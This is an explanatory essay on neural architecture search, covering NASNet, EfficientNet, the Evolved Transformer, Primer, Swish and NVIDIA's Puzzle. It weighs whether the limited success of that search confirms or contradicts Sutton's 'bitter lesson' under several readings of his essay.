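# Whether the limited success of architecture search confirms or contradicts the bitter lesson

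## What is the bitter lesson, and what is architecture search?

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in artificial intelligence, general methods that keep improving with more computation win in the long run over methods built on human knowledge. Richard Sutton made this claim in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay that names search and learning as the two methods that scale best. Architecture search uses computation to design neural networks, a job that engineers normally do. A program proposes designs, tests them and uses the results to propose better ones. This looks like a direct application of Sutton's advice, but architecture search mostly lost to a human design. The most capable AI models came to be based on the transformer, which a small group of people, most of them at Google, designed in 2017 and which companies then trained at ever greater scale.

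### Sutton's argument

The argument for the bitter lesson starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers nevertheless tend to work as if the amount of computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to make a program better. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years, and expert knowledge that helps as much as doubling the computation gives its inventor a two-year lead.

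Sutton grants that using knowledge and using computation need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice. Time spent on one is not spent on the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and hand-coded knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

Sutton supports this with four cases. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves and replies. Most computer-chess researchers had focused on human understanding of the game. They took the result badly, objecting that "brute force" was not a general strategy and was not how people played chess. Computer Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later. Researchers first put enormous work into using human knowledge of the game to reduce the need for search, but that work proved irrelevant, or worse, once others applied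 search effectively at scale. Learning also mattered in Go, where programs played against themselves to learn a value function, an estimate of how good a position is. Sutton groups learning with search because both let a program use a great deal of computation.

In the 1970s, DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others won with hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed much more computation. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and even more computation. Early computer vision systems looked for edges, simple solid shapes or SIFT features, a hand-designed way of describing distinctive points in an image. Sutton writes that modern neural networks discard all of this and use only convolution (explained below) and certain kinds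 of invariance.

He draws a four-step pattern from these cases. Researchers try to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even holds it back. Then a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which scales computation through search and learning. The lesson is bitter because researchers favoured the approach that lost.

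Sutton identifies search and learning as the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily", meaning they keep improving even with very large amounts of computation. He concludes by arguing that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop trying to build simple ways of thinking about space, objects or symmetries into their systems. They should build in only "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity. Such methods can find good approximations, and "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us". Readers disagree about whether this advice extends to the design of neural networks.

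### Architectures, weights and inductive bias

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights, a little at a time, until the network's outputs on example data come close to the right ones. The network's architecture, meaning which operations it contains and how they connect, stays fixed during training.

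*From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives a small example of how assumptions about a signal reduce the number of weights in a layer. The layer turns eight samples, such as successive readings from a microphone, into eight new numbers. If every output may depend on every input in its own way, the layer has 8 × 8 = 64 weights. If a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs in the signal, each weight can depend only on the offset between its input and output. That offset runs from −7 to 7, so only 15 free weights remain. If each output also depends only on the sample in its own position and the ones on either side, three weights remain, and the layer applies them at every position in the signal.

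These are three architectures for the same task. Training finds the values of the weights in each, but a person decided beforehand whether there would be 64, 15 or 3 of them. That choice builds in an assumption, called an inductive bias, that makes some patterns easier to learn than others. The three-weight layer needs far less data to learn a short pattern that can appear anywhere, but it cannot relate the first sample to the last on its own. Engineers stack several such layers to cover longer distances, so that later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones.

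The three-weight layer is a convolution. For images, a layer that maps a million pixels to a grid of the same size needs a trillion weights if every connection has its own weight. The first assumption cuts this to about four million, and the second cuts it to nine if each output depends only on a three-by-three window of pixels.

The transformer makes weaker assumptions about which parts of its input are near each other. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes it as relying on attention, an operation that lets every position in a text draw directly on every other position, with the strength of each link computed from the text itself. Earlier language networks mostly read a text one position after another, whereas a transformer can process all positions of a training text at once. Most large language models still broadly follow this design. The open models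 in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* up to November 2026 are largely stacks that alternate attention with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In most of these models, however, nearly every feed-forward layer is now a "mixture of experts", a set of many smaller networks of which only a few process any given piece of text. Several models also replace most of their attention layers with variants that need less computation.

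### The three parts of an architecture search

In architecture search, a program makes some of these decisions. *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey by Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2019), describes such a program by its search space, its search strategy and its way of estimating performance.

The search space is the set of architectures that the program can propose. A simple space contains only chains, in which each layer feeds the next, and the program chooses the number of layers, the operation each layer performs and the settings of that operation. A richer space also allows skip connections, which carry the output of an early layer directly to a much later one. People define the space, usually by drawing on what has worked before. This prior knowledge makes the space smaller and the search easier, but Elsken and colleagues warn that it also introduces a human bias, which may keep the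 program from finding building blocks that go beyond current human knowledge.

The search strategy is the method for choosing which candidates to try. An evolutionary strategy keeps a population of networks, makes a small change to a copy of one, such as adding a layer, then trains the copy and adds it to the population. Researchers used evolution to design neural networks as early as 1989. A gradient-based strategy has each layer compute a blend of all the available operations, adjusts the proportions by training, and at the end keeps the operation with the largest share. The simplest strategy picks candidates at random. Its result, from the same search space and with the same amount of compute, is the random-search baseline, which a more elaborate strategy has to beat to be worth using.

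The program must then evaluate each candidate. The direct way is to train the candidate fully and measure its accuracy on data it has not seen, but this takes so much computation that it limits how many candidates a search can try. Most searches therefore use a proxy test, which takes less computation because it uses a small model, little data or short training. Search compute is the total computation used for all these trials, as distinct from training compute, which goes into the one final model. A proxy test is useful only if the candidates that do best in it also do best at full size, which this report calls transfer across scale.

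### One cycle of Zoph and Le's system

Two researchers at Google Brain, Zoph and Le, brought architecture search into the mainstream with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), also traces the field's modern revival to their work. They searched using reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for good results, and tested mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes.

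A cycle begins with the controller, a small neural network that generates the description of another network one choice at a time. For each layer, it chooses a filter height and width (the dimensions of the window a convolution covers) from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. It assigns each option a probability, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and uses the result in making its next choice. It also chooses which earlier layers to add skip connections from. Even without skip connections, one layer allows 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, so a 15-layer network allows 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷.

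The system then builds the network the controller has described, which Zoph and Le call the child network, and trains it on 45,000 of the photographs for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. It measures the network's accuracy on another 5,000 photographs kept out of the training. The reward is the best accuracy from the last five epochs, cubed. Cubing widens the gaps between high accuracies, so 90% and 95% become rewards of about 0.73 and 0.86.

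Last comes the update of the controller. Nobody can calculate directly how a slightly different filter width would have changed the accuracy, so Zoph and Le use REINFORCE, a rule from 1992 that needs only the choices and the reward. For a batch of m child networks, the controller's weights θ move in the direction

(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ (Rₖ − b) ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ)

Here Rₖ is the reward of the k-th child network, aₜ is the t-th choice in its description, P is the probability that the controller gave to that choice, and b is a running average of earlier results. The term ∇ log P is the change in θ that would make the choice more likely. If b is 0.73, a reward of 0.86 makes each of the network's choices somewhat more probable next time, and a reward of 0.61 makes each less probable. Every choice in a network receives the same credit, whether or not it helped, so it takes many networks to show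 which choices mattered.

The system ran this cycle on 800 child networks at a time, with 100 copies of the controller handling eight each, until it had trained 12,800 architectures. Zoph and Le then took the architecture with the best accuracy on the held-out photographs, tuned its learning rate and a few other training settings, and trained it fully.

Zoph and Le made many of the choices themselves before the first cycle. They decided that the layers would be convolutions, which operations would accompany each one, and which sizes the controller could pick from. They took the child networks' training settings from earlier work on a human-designed network. Depth followed a schedule that started at six layers and added two after every 1,600 samples. In one version, they also fixed the positions of two pooling layers, which shrink the image grid, and had the controller design three-layer blocks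 whose internal connections were already set. After that search, they added 40 filters by hand to every layer of the winning network.

In a second experiment, on text, the controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a language network applies repeatedly as it moves through a sentence. The cell was structured as a tree. At each node, the controller chose whether to add or multiply two inputs and which of four simple functions to apply to the result. This allowed about 6 × 10¹⁶ designs, of which the controller could evaluate 15,000. Zoph and Le modelled the cell's memory on the LSTM, a recurrent cell that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed in 1997.

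### Searching for a single cell

A search that trains thousands of networks on a small collection of photographs takes far more computation on a large one such as ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition at the time. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues reduced the computation by searching for a smaller structure. They had noticed that the best human designs repeat the same small motif many times, so they let the controller design only the motif, called a cell, and stacked copies of it according to a template of their own. The copies have the same structure but learn separate weights.

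The controller designed two cells: a normal cell, which keeps the image grid the same size, and a reduction cell, which halves the grid's height and width. Each cell has five blocks, and each block requires five choices. The controller picks two inputs from the outputs already available, then an operation for each input, then a way to combine the two results. That makes 50 choices for both cells together, however deep the final network is. Zoph and colleagues took the 13 available operations from the literature, choosing ones that were common in convolutional networks designed by people.

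The researchers ran the searches only on CIFAR-10. To move to ImageNet, they kept the cells, added more reduction cells to the template because the images were larger, and trained all the weights from scratch. They chose the number of normal cells between reductions and the initial number of filters themselves, and followed a common rule of thumb by doubling the filters whenever the grid shrank. They described the new search space as the main contribution and said that the search method was not the focus of the work.

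Many later projects adopted cell-based search spaces. Elsken and colleagues list three advantages: the space is much smaller, cells transfer easily to other datasets, and repeated blocks had already proved useful in human designs. But someone still has to decide how many cells to use and how to connect them. Some projects copied this outer plan from a well-known human-designed network and searched only for the cells. Elsken and colleagues write that a search should ideally optimise the outer plan and the cells together, because otherwise researchers may find a good cell and still have to engineer the rest of the network by hand.

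## How much did architecture search achieve?

In image recognition, networks found by architecture search matched and then beat the best human designs on ImageNet from 2017 to 2019. The 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search* claims more broadly that search "has already outpaced the best human-designed architectures on many tasks". But in language models, search improved on the transformer without replacing it, and companies now use search mostly to make finished models cheaper to run.

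### Image recognition, 2017 to 2019

In the standard ImageNet test, a network sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and its accuracy is the share it classifies correctly on its first guess. Zoph and colleagues stacked the cells from their search into a network called NASNet-A, which reached 82.7%, compared with 81.5% for DPN-131, the best published human design. SENet, a newer human design, also reached 82.7%, but NASNet-A needed 39% fewer weights and 44% less computation per image. NASNet-A's lead in accuracy was larger among small networks meant for phones, where it reached 74.0%, compared with 70.9% for the best human design using about the same computation. The cells also helped with a task outside the search, finding and outlining objects in photographs. A system built on NASNet-A scored 43.1% on this task, and the best earlier system scored 39.1%.

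Some of NASNet's accuracy came from a new training technique rather than from its cells. Zoph and colleagues switched off random paths inside the cells, more often as training went on, and found that this helped a good deal. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, later put the technique's contribution on ImageNet at only 0.3 percentage points, so most of NASNet's lead over DPN-131 must have another source.

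Real and colleagues searched the same space of cells with evolution instead of a controller. They started with a population of 100 random architectures. To create each new candidate, they drew 25 members at random and changed one connection or operation in the most accurate one. They then removed the oldest member of the population, even if it was the best. A network can score well once by luck, but under this rule a design survives only if its descendants keep scoring well when trained again. The search produced AmoebaNet-A after evaluating 20,000 networks.

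AmoebaNet-A was barely more accurate than NASNet-A at about the same size (82.8% against 82.7%). Real and colleagues then enlarged it by hand until they ran out of memory. With 469 million weights, it reached a record 83.9%. This gain of 1.1 points was nearly as large as NASNet-A's lead over DPN-131. Another team enlarged the design further, to 557 million weights, and this version, called GPipe, raised the record to 84.3%.

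Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, reached the same 84.3% with 66 million weights. They split the work between a search and a scaling rule. The search looked for a small network that scored well on

accuracy × (FLOPs / T)^(−0.07)

where FLOPs is the computation the network needs for one image and T is a target of 400 million. A network that needs twice the target has its accuracy multiplied by about 0.95, so it would have to reach roughly 81% to tie with a network that gets 77% on target. The winner, EfficientNet-B0, reached 77.1% with 5.3 million weights. ResNet-50, a widely used human design, had 76.0% with 26 million weights and more than ten times the computation.

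Tan and Le then enlarged B0 into seven bigger networks, B1 to B7, without searching again. Each step of their rule multiplies the number of layers by 1.2, the layer width by 1.1, and the image height and width by 1.15, which roughly doubles the computation.

| Searched network | Accuracy, weights, operations per image | Best human-designed rival |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | 82.7%, 89 million, 23.8 billion | SENet: 82.7%, 146 million, 42.3 billion |
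| NASNet-A, phone size | 74.0%, 5.3 million, 0.56 billion | ShuffleNet: 70.9%, about 5 million, 0.52 billion |
| AmoebaNet-A | 82.8%, 87 million, 23.1 billion | SENet, as above |
| AmoebaNet-A, enlarged | 83.9%, 469 million, 104 billion | SENet, as above |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.9%, 19 million, 4.2 billion | SENet, as above |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.3%, 66 million, 37 billion | SENet, as above |

The comparison people usually quote, B7 against GPipe, is between two designs found by search. Comparing B4 with SENet, which people designed, is a fairer test of search. The result is still impressive, since B4 is slightly more accurate and uses about a tenth of the computation.

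It is harder to tell how much of this the search contributed. Tan and Le credit better architectures, better scaling and training settings tuned for EfficientNet. The scaling rule also helps human designs: it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.0% to 78.8%. EfficientNet's main building block comes from MobileNetV2, a human design for phones, and Tan and Le added a component from SENet. MobileNetV2 enlarged by the same rule reached 77.4% with 1.3 billion operations, while EfficientNet-B2 reached 80.1% with 1.0 billion. The search may explain part of that 2.7-point gap, but so may the SENet component and the training settings. Human-designed networks later matched EfficientNet with better training recipes.

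### Two attempts to improve the transformer

Google researchers soon applied the same methods to language. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes their search for a better translation network. The search space held about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ designs, built from convolutions, attention and other known layers. The researchers made sure that these designs included the transformer, then filled the starting population with copies of it.

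The searches depended on starting from the transformer. In a trial, So and colleagues ran the search three times from the transformer and three times from random designs, then compared the winners by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The winners averaged 4.50 when the search started from the transformer and 5.23 when it started from random designs. The transformer itself scored 4.75, so the searches from random designs did worse on average than the human design they were meant to beat.

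The full search tried 15,000 designs, and more than 13,000 failed an early check and got no further training. It produced the Evolved Transformer, which adds wide convolutions and parallel branches to the lower part of each block and keeps the upper part almost identical to the original Transformer's.

So and colleagues judged translations from English to German by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with translations by people. Their best model scored 29.8, a record, but the best earlier human design had 29.7 with slightly fewer weights. Against the original transformer, trained under the same conditions, the advantage shrank as the models grew:

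| Weights in the transformer | Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 21.3 | 22.0 | 0.7 |
| 61 million | 27.7 | 28.2 | 0.5 |
| 125 million | 28.5 | 28.9 | 0.4 |
| 210 million | 28.8 | 29.0 | 0.2 |

The reduction in size was more useful. An Evolved Transformer with 131 million weights slightly outscored the transformer with 210 million, using 37.6% fewer weights. So and colleagues suspected that the largest models were overfitting, or starting to memorise their training text, and found that making the Evolved Transformer deeper instead of wider recovered some of its lead. Two years later, *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reported a score of 29.7 at about the same size, after three days of training on eight graphics processors. A margin of a tenth of a point is too small to support much of a conclusion.

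The second attempt, *Primer* (So et al., 2021), built networks from elementary instructions, such as adding two arrays, taking a logarithm or multiplying by a matrix, instead of arranging ready-made layers. Attention was not one of these instructions, but it could be built from them. Each candidate had the equivalent of a fixed training budget in which to reach the lowest perplexity it could, so a change that made every training step slower could still win if the model then needed far fewer steps.

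With this much freedom, 78% of random programs as long as the transformer's broke down numerically within five minutes of training. So the researchers again started from copies of the transformer and evolved them through about 25,000 candidates.

Two of the changes the search found account for most of the gain. The first is to the activation function, a simple formula that a network applies to each number between two layers. The original transformer used ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Primer squares the result, so 3 becomes 9 and −2 still becomes 0. The second change adds a small convolution inside attention. Before the network compares positions in the text, it mixes the numbers at each position with those at the two positions before it. Other changes helped little or not at all. For example, the winning program multiplied some of its values by −1.12,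 which had no apparent benefit.

In the most quoted test, on a model with about 500 million weights, Primer needed 4.2 times less training compute than the original design of T5, a Google language model, to reach the same perplexity. But T5's design was no longer the best that people had. So and colleagues also trained a strengthened version with several known improvements, and their figures allow a closer comparison:

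| Perplexity reached | Original T5 | Strengthened T5 | Primer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 chip-hours | 4,600 | 3,800 |
| 12.69 | not reached | 16,500 | 8,300 |

At the first level of quality, the known improvements had already achieved most of the reduction in training compute, and Primer cut the remaining compute by another 17%. At the second level, Primer cut the remaining compute by half. The reduction depends on where the comparison stops because a model of fixed size learns more slowly as training goes on, and the weaker design slows down first. So et al. warn that training the baseline for too long can inflate such ratios, and say they copied T5's published settings to avoid this.

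The largest test of Primer used a model with 1.9 billion weights. At that size, Primer needed a third of the training compute to match a transformer. On 27 language tasks, it did better than the transformer on five, worse on one and equally well on the rest. Unlike the Evolved Transformer, it showed no sign of losing its advantage as models got larger. But the largest models were already far bigger in 2021, and in models that fill in missing words, Primer did no better than the strengthened transformer.

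### Which searched parts survived

The most widely used product of these searches is a single formula. *Searching for Activation Functions* (Ramachandran, Zoph and Le, 2017) looked for a replacement for ReLU. The search program combined simple functions, such as squares, sines, maxima and exponentials, into candidate formulas. It put each candidate into a small image network, trained the network briefly on CIFAR-10 and recorded its accuracy. It tried every combination for short formulas and used a controller like Zoph and Le's for longer ones.

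The best formula, which the researchers named Swish, is

Swish(x) = x · σ(βx), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so Swish lets large positive numbers through almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. With β = 1, an input of 2 gives 1.76 and an input of −1 gives −0.27, where ReLU would give 2 and 0. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points in the phone-sized NASNet-A and by 0.6 points in Inception-ResNet-v2, a large network designed by humans. Ramachandran and colleagues note that a year of human work on the Inception family had raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

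However, people had already found the formula. Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that Swish with β = 1 is the same function that Elfwing and others had proposed for reinforcement learning earlier in 2017. The search added evidence that the function worked well across many large networks. This evidence has some value because human designers had proposed alternatives to ReLU, but none had been widely adopted.

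Swish then entered language models through another human design. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, combined it with gating, an older idea in which one set of numbers controls how much of another set passes through. The resulting layer, SwiGLU, replaces the transformer's feed-forward layer with

(Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

The layer multiplies its input x by two separate weight matrices, W and V. It applies Swish to the first result, multiplies the two results number by number (⊗), and uses a third matrix, W₂, to bring the output back to the size of x. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) calls SwiGLU a standard component of open language models, citing Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 as examples. These models use Swish with β = 1, the version that people had proposed first.

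Primer's squared ReLU has spread less. It is simpler than SwiGLU and did better in tests by So and colleagues, but all four of those model families use SwiGLU. NVIDIA, however, chose squared ReLU for its Nemotron-4 models in 2024. The cells of NASNet and AmoebaNet have no counterpart in these language models. The parts that lasted are small enough to describe in one line, and an engineer can add them to an existing design without other changes.

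### Fitting finished models to hardware

Architecture search has been used more consistently on models that are already trained. A company must run its model for every user, so a version that runs twice as fast on the same chip halves the cost of running it. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA searched for a faster version of Llama-3.1-70B, Meta's open model with 70 billion weights.

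The model has 80 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The search could keep the original attention part, use one of three versions that store less information about earlier text, replace it with a single matrix multiplication, or delete it. It could keep the feed-forward part at full width, cut it to one of six smaller widths between 87% and 10% of the original, replace it with a single matrix multiplication, or delete it. That gives 6 × 9 = 54 options per layer and 54⁸⁰, or about 10¹³⁸, possible models.

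Nobody could train even a representative sample of these, so Bercovich and colleagues broke the problem into pieces:

1. They trained each replacement part on its own to imitate the part it would replace, feeding it the same inputs and penalising differences in the output. Because they trained attention parts and feed-forward parts separately, they needed at most (6 + 9) × 80 = 1,200 pieces, instead of 54 × 80 = 4,320 complete layers.
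2. They scored how much each replacement would hurt the model, and measured its cost in memory and time on the actual chip.
3. A standard optimisation method, mixed-integer programming, then picked one option for every layer so that the total score was as good as possible within the limits on memory and speed.
4. They put the chosen pieces together and trained the whole model to imitate the original. This step was necessary because the parts had learned from the original model's clean inputs, and in the new model each layer has to cope with the errors of the layers before it.

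The resulting model has 51 billion weights, fits on a single H100 processor and handles 2.17 times as much text per second as the original, while keeping 98.4% of the original's benchmark accuracy. The additional training used at most 45 billion tokens (word pieces), about 0.3% of the 15 trillion used for the original. The layers are irregular, with attention reduced or missing in many of them, a pattern a human designer would be unlikely to choose.

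The gain is real, but almost every option in the search is a smaller or simpler version of something the transformer already had. The order of the layers and the way they connect came from Meta's engineers, and most of the model's knowledge came from its original training.

NVIDIA has kept using search in this way. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes how the company cut a model from 120 billion weights, with 12 billion active for any one token, to 74 billion, with 9 billion active, so that it could run on a home computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. The engineers calculated how many weights would fit if each were stored in very few bits, and used that number as the target size. A small trainable component called the architecture router selects which parts of the large model to keep. It is trained with one penalty for missing the target size and another for differing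 from the large model's answers. The smaller model's weights are trained with only the second penalty. The engineers made other choices beforehand, such as how many expert networks process each token.

Some searches design small models from the start instead of shrinking large ones. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) describes a search for small language models that combine several layer types, including attention and Mamba, a human-designed layer that carries a fixed-size summary of the text so far. The main aim was a fast response. When the researchers instead searched for the best use of a limited number of weights, the resulting model scored over 1.21% higher on commonsense questions than every rival they tested with about 500 million weights. *LLMForge* (2026) applies search to language models for phones and similar devices, taking the hardware into account. It builds partly on Jet-Nemotron, a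 2025 model by Gu, Hu and others, whose subtitle includes the phrase "post neural architecture search", meaning a search that begins after training. Liquid AI used architecture search for LFM2, its family of models for phones and laptops, and Meta has developed a search framework called Composer.

### The leading models of 2026

Raschka's gallery shows that the most capable open models still broadly follow the transformer's basic plan. The blog essay *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a survey in which Fichtl and others checked the ten best models on each major benchmark and found only transformers. The essay also describes a shift towards hybrids. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, for example, has three layers of a kind of attention that needs less compute for every layer of full attention, and AI21's Jamba has seven Mamba layers for every attention layer. These changes are larger than any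 Primer introduced, but people invented the new layers, as they did mixtures of experts. Search may have helped to settle some of the proportions.

The strongest models are closed, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose their architectures, so any of these models could contain a component found by search. Open models are only indirect evidence about whether they do, but they show that a laboratory can come close to the strongest models without using an architecture found by search.

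People, not architecture search, supplied the basic design of large language models. Architecture search did better in image recognition between 2017 and 2019, where it produced more accurate networks for a given amount of computation, and it still has little competition from hand design in fitting trained models to particular chips. It also had some success in language, where Primer's savings were large and held for models with up to nearly two billion weights. But the Evolved Transformer, Primer and Puzzle all began with a transformer that people had designed, and the one trial that began with random designs did worse than that transformer.

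## Does the bitter lesson recommend architecture search?

Whether the record of architecture search counts against the bitter lesson depends on whether Sutton's advice applies to neural network design. Readers of his essay can defend three answers, partly because "search" and "learning" each refer to several uses of computation.

### Search during play, training, and search over designs

A chess program searches while it plays. Michael Nielsen, in a commentary on Sutton's essay, notes that Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, evaluated about 200 million positions per second at its peak. Its engineers had finished the program before the game began, and each search only produced the next move. A language model that tries several lines of reasoning before it answers uses computation in much the same way.

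Training also uses computation, but unlike a search for a move it changes the system permanently, by adjusting the weights.

Architecture search happens even earlier, before the final training run, and it tests far fewer candidates. Zoph and Le's system tested 12,800 networks in total, while Deep Blue could evaluate that many chess positions in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

In Sutton's essay, the chess programs searched during play, the Go programs combined such search with a learned value function, and the speech and vision systems won by learning. No program designed the learner in any of these cases. The vision systems, for example, used convolution, which people had designed. When the essay appeared in March 2019, networks found by architecture search held the ImageNet record, but Sutton does not mention them.

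Sutton's closing advice against building in simple ideas about space or symmetries is broader. It covers convolution, which builds in a symmetry by treating every position in an image alike. Taken literally, the advice implies that a program should discover convolution for itself. Yet Sutton also writes that modern networks use "only" convolution and certain invariances, which suggests he considers these too minor to worry about.

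### Architecture search as the next step

One reading of the bitter lesson, which can be called the next-step reading, is that a good architecture is a discovery like any other, so the search for it should be "by our methods, not by us". Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) made the fullest case for this view two months after Sutton's essay. Clune argues that most researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and assume somebody will eventually fit them together. His partial list has more than fifty blocks, including convolution, attention and activation functions. A block that works well with some of the others may not work with the rest, so combining dozens of them could take a very large team years.

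Clune proposes an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn all of this instead. It would search for architectures, learn the rules by which networks learn, and generate the environments they train in. His main evidence is the history of machine learning. In computer vision, hand-written systems gave way to programs that learned how to use hand-designed features, and from about 2012 to networks that learned the features too. Clune expects learned architectures to replace hand-designed ones in the same way. He cites Sutton's essay in support and points out that Darwinian evolution, a very simple algorithm, has produced intelligence once, although it needed an enormous amount of computation.

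He predicted that architecture search would replace hand design "in the years and decades to come". He also thought hand design would probably produce better systems in the near to middle term, so the transformer's success up to 2026 does not refute his prediction.

Clune's answer to the objection about cost is weaker. He writes that architecture search is expensive, but that training deep networks was expensive in 2010 too. Cheaper computation makes any given network cheaper to train, but laboratories respond by training larger networks, and a search that takes a thousand full training runs still uses a thousand times as much computation as one run. That ratio improves only if researchers find a way to test each candidate with less computation or to test fewer candidates.

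Frank Hutter, a co-author of the 2019 survey of architecture search, makes this ratio central to his own research programme. In *Deep Learning 2.0*, he argues that deep learning freed experts from designing features, but now they have to choose architectures and training settings by trial and error. He wants software to choose all of these together, because they may interact. He aims to do this with three to five times the computation of an ordinary training run. Early evolutionary searches took about 10,000 times as long as a single run, and Hutter doubts that anything so slow can compete with human experts.

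Hutter calls his programme "destined to succeed" because everyone involved, from researchers to policymakers, would want it. That is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that anyone can reach his cost target. He also accepts that someone still has to choose the search space. *Automated Machine Learning, or Deep Learning 2.0* (Hutter, 2024) still described learning the best architectures as the logical next step.

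Someone who accepted this argument in 2019 would have expected searched architectures to spread as computation grew. Searched architectures held the records in image recognition for about two years, but language models then grew by a factor of thousands using an architecture designed by people. This counts against the lesson on the next-step reading, though Clune's "decades" have not yet passed.

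### Human knowledge in disguise

A defender of the lesson can answer that these searches were never general methods, because they used computation only to choose among human ideas. Zoph and colleagues took their 13 operations from networks that people had designed, and So and colleagues filled their starting population with transformers. If so, the disappointing results confirm the lesson, because they fit the pattern Sutton describes, in which built-in knowledge helps at first and then progress levels off.

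It also implies that, with enough computation, searches should do better when people fix less in advance. Several groups have tried this. Hutter seems to have found the usual parts too narrow. One aim of his EU-funded project, according to the European Commission, is to learn "qualitatively new architectures" and building blocks from scratch.

Deep Blue is a problem for this reading. Nielsen points out that it judged positions by about 8,000 features, many of which drew on expert knowledge of chess. One gave a rook about half the usual credit for a file (a column of the board) blocked by a pawn of its own color, if that pawn might be able to capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's engineers considered this feature critical in the second game against Kasparov. If hand-picked operations disqualify architecture search as a general method, then Deep Blue's hand-picked features ought to disqualify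 it too, and Sutton could no longer cite his best-known example.

A better test is whether more computation keeps helping despite the built-in knowledge. Faster chips let Deep Blue look further ahead, whatever its features were. More compute stops helping an architecture search once it finds the best arrangement of the parts it has been given, even if a much better network exists outside the search space. This is a reason, under the disguised-knowledge reading, to treat the two cases differently, but it applies only if the searches came close to the best designs available to them.

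### Knowledge inside the agent

Sutton's wording also allows a narrower interpretation. He complains that researchers try to build knowledge "into their agents", and he wants agents that "can discover like we can". His examples are knowledge of particular domains, such as chess strategy, the human vocal tract and edges in images. On this reading, someone who designs a learner with no built-in knowledge of chess has followed his advice, however much ingenuity the design required. Sutton then takes no position on whether people or search algorithms should design the learner, and the record of architecture search has no bearing on his lesson.

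This reading fits both the transformer and the vision example, in which a human design won. It also answers the roboticist Rodney Brooks's objection that search and learning succeed only because of human design choices, as *The Wrong Classroom* (Bailey, 2019) summarises it.

But domain knowledge is hard to separate from the design of a learner. Convolution, for example, builds in an assumption about images. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* identifies a similar difficulty with training data. Sutton writes about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, and this focus leaves a "giant loophole" for knowledge that enters through text other people wrote.

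### What Sutton has said since

Sutton's later remarks mostly support the agents-only reading. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that clever design is still necessary: "You need fancy algorithms, but you want fancy algorithms that will scale with computation."

He has also been designing such an agent, called OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), which would set its own sub-problems and keep learning while in use. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he thinks the core of a generally intelligent agent could be "something like five pages of code". He conceded that he could not yet show large-scale examples of OaK, mainly because the field lacks reliable methods for continual learning.

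Some researchers find this inconsistent. After Sutton presented OaK at a conference in 2025, the podcast TalkRL recorded several audience members' reactions. Jake Beck found it odd that Sutton had warned against building in structure and then spent the rest of the talk specifying it. Beck would rather have a program learn how to plan and how to learn, an approach called meta-learning. Alex Goldie argued that relying on human intuition, as OaK does, limits how good the system can become. Both were applying the next-step reading to Sutton's own work. Another researcher recalled Sutton answering that he does not mind people building in such assumptions, but that they should not be proud of it.

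Sutton does, however, want to automate one part of what designers do, which is making networks generalise well, so that what they learn in one situation helps them in others. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, he and Dwarkesh Patel discussed why some networks do this. "Humans did it," Sutton said. "The researchers did it." He argued that training makes a network solve the problems it has seen, and that people then try different things until they find a representation that carries over to new ones. He regretted that the field has very few automatic methods for this, and said that modern deep learning uses none of them. His description fits much of what architecture designers do.

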